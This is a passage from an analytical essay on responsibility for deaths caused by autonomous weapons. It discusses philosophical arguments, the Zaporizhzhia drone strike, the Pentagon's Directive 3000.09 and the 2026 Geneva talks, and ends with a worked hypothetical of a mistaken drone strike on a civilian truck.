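In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept Sparrow's just-war framework but reject his conclusion. They compare weapons to bridges. Engineers design a bridge to tolerate a certain load. If it collapses under a lighter load, the designer or builder may be at fault. If it collapses because somebody drove an overweight lorry onto it, the driver is at fault. If it collapses in a storm worse than any reasonable standard covers, there may be nobody to blame, yet we don't conclude that building bridges is wrong.

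In the same way, a government should decide how reliable an autonomous weapon must be and in which conditions armies may use it. The manufacturer answers if the weapon falls short of the standard, and the commander answers for using it in the wrong conditions. Some deaths will still be nobody's fault. Simpson and Müller think this can be acceptable if the weapon distributes risk fairly, which means it must not protect soldiers by exposing civilians to more danger than human soldiers would.

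That condition greatly narrows Simpson and Müller's defence of autonomous weapons. Russia has published no reliability standard for the Molniya, and Ukraine says it was testing the drone over an inhabited city. By Simpson and Müller's standard, the attack was unjustified unless the Russians had good evidence that the drone was no more dangerous to civilians than a remotely piloted one. They might still reply to Sparrow that anyone who used the drone without that evidence is responsible.

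Human control protects civilians only when the operators want to protect them and judge well. A pilot watching live video might have steered around the building in Zaporizhzhia, or seen the people and turned away. But Russian pilots with live video have also attacked civilians on purpose, and a United Nations inquiry found in 2025 that they had done so systematically in Kherson, another city in southern Ukraine. The Predator crew over Uruzgan also had live video, and still played down the reports of children.

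Soldiers don't necessarily want to give up that control, however often people misuse it. Semafor reported that a Ukrainian commander called autonomous drones "a risk for the whole world" and predicted that "we will be living in a Terminator movie". The commander was warning about where the technology could lead and did not compare human and machine errors.

A simpler reply to Sparrow is that commanders answer for the risks they accept. The military lawyer Michael Schmitt argued along these lines in 2013, noting that people still decide how to program a weapon and when to use it. On this view, the officer is to blame for releasing a weapon that might make a bad decision and that no one could stop, not for the decision itself. Sparrow would object that it is unfair to punish someone for an act they could not predict. But an officer may be able to foresee the range of likely errors without foreseeing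 the particular one, just as a person who fires into the air in a crowded street can foresee that the bullet may hit someone without knowing whom.

This reply fits the Zaporizhzhia facts best. The danger to bystanders came from attacking a working petrol station in a city with an experimental drone that nobody could recall, and all of that was known before launch. The reply would fit less well if the Russians had tested the drone extensively and aimed it at an isolated military fuel depot, but its software had unexpectedly steered it towards a propane tank behind a hospital. The officer might then have taken a small and reasonable risk, and punishing the officer for three deaths would be hard to justify. Sparrow's gap would then be real, though much smaller than he suggested.

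### Rules that reach beyond individual intent

Castellanos-Jankiewicz published his article three days before governments met in Geneva to discuss a treaty on autonomous weapons. He argues that software which learns from data can behave in ways its designers did not foresee, so attackers cannot meet the legal requirement to predict what it will do. In a swarm, no single decision starts each attack. If jamming cuts a drone's link behind enemy lines, it may be impossible to find out what the drone detected. If the drone unforeseeably kills someone while the link is down, its commander is unlikely to face prosecution. He proposes enforceable obligations for states that use unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that build them.

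The word "unforeseeably" doesn't describe Zaporizhzhia well, because the operators could foresee deaths at a petrol station. He also calls the soldier who makes a deliberate choice an obsolete legal fiction, because people and machines now share so many decisions. That description fits Uruzgan, with its chain of screeners, pilots and command posts, better than Zaporizhzhia, where somebody apparently typed in the location of a particular station.

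His concern about evidence is more convincing. Investigators of the Uruzgan attack had radio transcripts, and Mark Binskin could watch the video that Israeli operators saw before they attacked the aid convoy. A drone without a link leaves its operators no such recording. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia got their evidence because some of the drones failed to explode and the makers had not encrypted a computer. They would have learned less from better-made drones. A rule requiring each autonomous weapon to store a protected record of what it detected and attacked could help, but the record might burn with the drone, and an army with something to hide would have little reason to install a recorder. States could more reliably keep the records they make before launch, including test results, the target list and the name of the officer who approved the mission.

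New duties for states would also remove the need to prove what one person knew. But Russia is already responsible for its army's unlawful attacks, so a treaty would add most by specifying which weapons are too unpredictable to use and by creating a body that could investigate. Without some means of enforcement, the families would be in much the same position as under existing law.

The case for making companies liable depends on the company. Nvidia made a general-purpose computer and says it sold none in Russia, though it cannot track modules after resellers buy them. Ukrainian intelligence found another of these computers in a Russian cruise missile, with markings that dated it to March 2025, well after Western governments had restricted such exports. Those facts may justify stricter checks on resellers, but the developers who trained the drone to look for propane tanks had far more control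 over the weapon than Nvidia did. If those developers work in Russia, the victims' families would have little chance of enforcing a foreign court's judgment against them.

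## Written rules on human judgment: the Pentagon directive and the Geneva talks

The American military has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, and governments have discussed international rules in Geneva for more than ten years. Neither effort has produced a rule that a person must approve every shot. The Pentagon's policy assigns duties to particular American officials, commanders and trainers. The Geneva talks could lead to rules for many governments, but states have not decided whether those rules will be binding.

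### What the Pentagon directive requires

The latest published version of the policy is the Department of Defense's *DOD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its main rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping this ambiguity from the 2012 version. CNAS (2023), a Washington research institute, noted that changing the phrase would have been very significant because it had been central to the American position at the United Nations.

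The rule does not specify when people must use their judgment. A commander can use it beforehand, by choosing the weapon, the search area, the hours and the kind of target, and then let the machine attack on its own. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can attack this way, and it sets out how officials may approve such weapons. Requiring approval of every shot can also be impractical, since a base under heavy missile attack may have only seconds to respond.

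Requiring approval might not achieve much. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional human rights commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," because the person pressing it may lack the time or information to challenge the machine (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Hawley reached a similar conclusion about the Patriot operator's veto.

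The directive's more specific duties concern the conditions for good judgment:

- **Displays** must show trained operators which actions they need to take and which the system will take. They must also show the system's status and how to switch its functions on and off.
- **Limits** on time and area must match what the commander and operator intended. If the weapon can't finish its attack within them, it must stop or ask for more human input.
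- **Training** is up to each armed service, which must certify that operators know what the system can do and how to use it lawfully. Commanders also have to understand its limitations.
- **Testing** must be realistic and must look for behaviour that nobody anticipated, whichever purchasing route the weapon takes. Changes to the software require further tests.

The rule on displays addresses the kind of misunderstanding that led to the loss of Lieutenant White's jet in 2003. The rule on training is weaker because it sets no minimum hours or experience, so an armed service could certify a novice after a short course and still comply. The rule on testing relies partly on the Pentagon's test office, which must set standards for these trials but lost most of its civilian staff in 2025.

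The directive calls for the risk of unintended attacks to be "acceptable", and states that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing. It makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing work on minimum standards of reliability, but contains no figure. Two programmes could therefore tolerate very different error rates and both claim to comply.

### Senior review and its exemptions

A new autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice. Before formal development, three officials must agree: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before troops receive it, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. They must check the tests, the training, the displays, the legal review and how the design deals with risks to anyone who isn't a target.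 An investigator would therefore know whom to question about the decision to accept the weapon, but the directive sets no penalty for approving one too readily.

Four groups of weapons do not need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected
- weapons under an operator's supervision that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks
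- weapons under an operator's supervision that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming

The last three exemptions cover only attacks on equipment. But an aircraft counts as equipment even with people inside, so a system like Patriot fits the second exemption even though it has killed three airmen. The rules on testing, training and displays still apply to it.

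The first exemption depends on how specifically the operator chooses the target. An operator who picks out a particular formation of tanks has selected a target, and a weapon that attacks only those tanks is semi-autonomous. If the operator tells it to attack any tank of a certain model, it is autonomous. Just Security points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous in use. The safeguard on such a weapon is an instruction that its users may be under pressure to ignore.

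The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it probably doesn't cover decision-support software such as Maven. If investigators are right that people relied too much on AI before the Minab strike, these rules would not have addressed the problem.

### The unfinished revision

President Trump ordered an update of the directive on June 5, 2026, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*. The memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to complete the update and required a review every year after that because AI changes so quickly. One expert told Breaking Defense that the memorandum contained "a lot more continuity here than change" and that the Pentagon had already announced the update. Another expert thought the deadline was realistic only for modest changes.

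Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, was more worried and asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would reduce the dangers if a quick revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their judgment. The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to put some principles into law. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the committee's defence bill of June 10 emphasised human judgment and ultimate human responsibility, while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

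There is no confirmed public account of a new directive. On September 16, almost two weeks after the deadline, Oliverio still described the 2023 requirements as current. In early November Hegseth ordered faster approval of weapons that shoot down drones. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that officials must now record any delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction". She mentions no change to the directive, and many of these weapons would qualify for the exemption for defending bases, but officials who must justify every delay have less reason to ask for another test.

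The deputy defense secretary may waive the senior review for "urgent military need" (Congressional Research Service, 2026). This power does not extend to the separate sections on testing and training. The 2026 defence act addresses the notification of waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws. No waiver is publicly known, but that is weak evidence that none exists. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly refused to discuss even which weapons had gone through the review.

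### What states have accepted in Geneva

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as blinding lasers. A country can join the convention without accepting every protocol. The members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

In 2019 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed eleven guiding principles for autonomous weapons. Under these principles, people must remain responsible for decisions to use such weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and armed forces must operate them within a responsible chain of command. In 2023 the convention's expert group agreed that some control over these weapons is needed to comply with the law of war. It also agreed that, where necessary, states should limit the types of target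 and the area, duration and scale of an operation, and give users suitable training and instructions.

These points resemble the Pentagon's rules, but they are less detailed and leave each government to decide what is necessary. They also do not require a person to approve each attack. The group then began drafting elements of a possible agreement. The chair's 2024 and 2025 drafts called for human judgment and control suited to the context, combining the American term, "judgment", with "control", which many other countries prefer. Delegates can still change that wording.

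According to an article in The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional development, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025. Britain's policy refers to "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". "Control" suggests that somebody can still influence the weapon after launch, while an officer can exercise "judgment" entirely before launch. But neither word specifies how much a person must know or how quickly that person must be able to intervene, so a treaty that adopted "meaningful human control" could leave these questions as open as the Pentagon did with "appropriate".

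Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has made a more precise proposal, which would ban autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable and those that target people. It would allow others under strict conditions. For example, they could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and armies could use them only where no civilians are present. A person would have to supervise them and be able to intervene in time. A drone without a data link, like the one that struck Zaporizhzhia, could not meet the last condition.

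### The November 2026 conference

The convention's 128 members met in Geneva for a five-day review conference that ran into the early hours of Saturday, November 21. They agreed that the expert group should spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international agreement on autonomous weapons. They will decide only afterward whether the agreement becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to Jurist, a legal news site.

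The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and had settled on "elaborate". He told the news agency AFP that the next stage should be to work out which weapons the law of war already forbids and which states can allow but regulate (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

The main positions at the conference were:

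- **The United States** preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. American diplomats had argued in a 2018 working paper that automation could make attacks more accurate and so spare civilians.
- **Russia** raised procedural objections and maintained that the existing law of war already covers these weapons. It referred to its own 2024 paper, which argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against countries' defence interests.
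- **Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama** led the campaign for a binding protocol. Supporters of a protocol argued that governments had not written the laws of war with automated targeting decisions in mind.

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. A law professor's post, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), reproduces a news report that nearly 100 countries favoured talks on a binding ban. The campaigners' description is more careful, because a state can be open to negotiations without supporting a ban.

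Switzerland's foreign ministry called the decision "a significant step forward". Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down", and the ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately. The decision commits the United States and Russia to two years of drafting, but either can still block a binding protocol in 2028 or choose not to join one that is adopted.

Supporters could instead write a treaty outside the convention, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. That would remove the veto and probably produce stricter rules. But the United States and Russia have joined neither treaty, so a similar one might not bind the armies most likely to use autonomous weapons.

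### A hypothetical strike on a civilian truck

Suppose an American sergeant, trained and certified, launches an armed drone to search an area for one hour. The drone may attack any vehicle that it recognises as a certain model of rocket launcher. It mistakes a civilian truck carrying drainpipes for a launcher and kills the driver.

Under the directive, this drone is autonomous because the sergeant chose a class of vehicle rather than a specific one. It was searching for targets, not defending a base, so no exemption applies and the Pentagon had to approve it twice or grant a waiver. The strike is also an "unintended engagement", the directive's term for force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not mean to attack. The table shows which duties an investigator would examine. Its Geneva column lists the points governments agreed on in 2019 and 2023, which are political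 commitments and create no duties for individuals.

| Who | Duty under the directive | Nearest Geneva point | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senior officials who reviewed the drone | Check its tests, training, displays and risks to civilians | States should ensure that its use can comply with the law | Both approvals or the waiver, and the test results the officials saw |
| The Army and its developers | Test the drone realistically, retest changed software and certify operators | States should provide training and instructions | Error rates for civilian trucks, software version and the sergeant's training record |
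| The commander | Use the drone only as tested and approved, and with appropriate care | States should limit targets, area, duration and scale | Orders, maps and intelligence on civilian traffic |
| The sergeant | Operate it with appropriate care and follow the rules of engagement | A responsible chain of command must operate the weapon | The settings entered, the display and any warnings |

The choice of area could matter more than anything the sergeant did. Suppose the software mistakes one civilian truck in 500 for a launcher, its errors are independent, and no real launchers are nearby. If 20 trucks pass during the hour, the chance of at least one mistake is about 4 percent (1 − 0.998²⁰). On a busy road with 200 trucks, it is about 33 percent (1 − 0.998²⁰⁰). The drone and the operator are the same in both cases, but whoever chose the busy road made a mistaken attack about eight times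 as likely.

The commander could make that comparison only if testers had measured the error rate with realistic traffic. If they had tried the drone only in an empty desert, the senior officials should have noticed before approving it. If the tests had revealed the problem with pipes and the Army had left it out of the training course, the Army would be more at fault than the commander. The sergeant would be at fault for entering the wrong area or ignoring a warning, but not for failing to stop an attack that the display never showed.

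The directive sets no punishments for neglecting these duties, so the Army would have to discipline anyone who did so under its ordinary rules. A war crimes charge would be unlikely to succeed if the person had made an honest mistake.

The investigator might also struggle to reconstruct the last few seconds. The directive requires technology that the relevant personnel can audit and understand, but it does not specifically require a recorder that survives the attack. There should be written records of the approvals and test results, though the Pentagon could classify them. Neither the directive nor the points agreed in Geneva give the driver's family or a foreign government a right to see them.

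Finally, the records might show that the officials studied good tests, the commander chose the quiet road and the sergeant followed every instruction, but the 4 percent risk still came true. Nobody would have broken the directive, although several people would have knowingly accepted a small chance of killing someone like the driver. This would be close to the responsibility gap that Sparrow described. The Geneva drafters could narrow the gap by requiring the state to compensate the family whether or not anyone was at fault.
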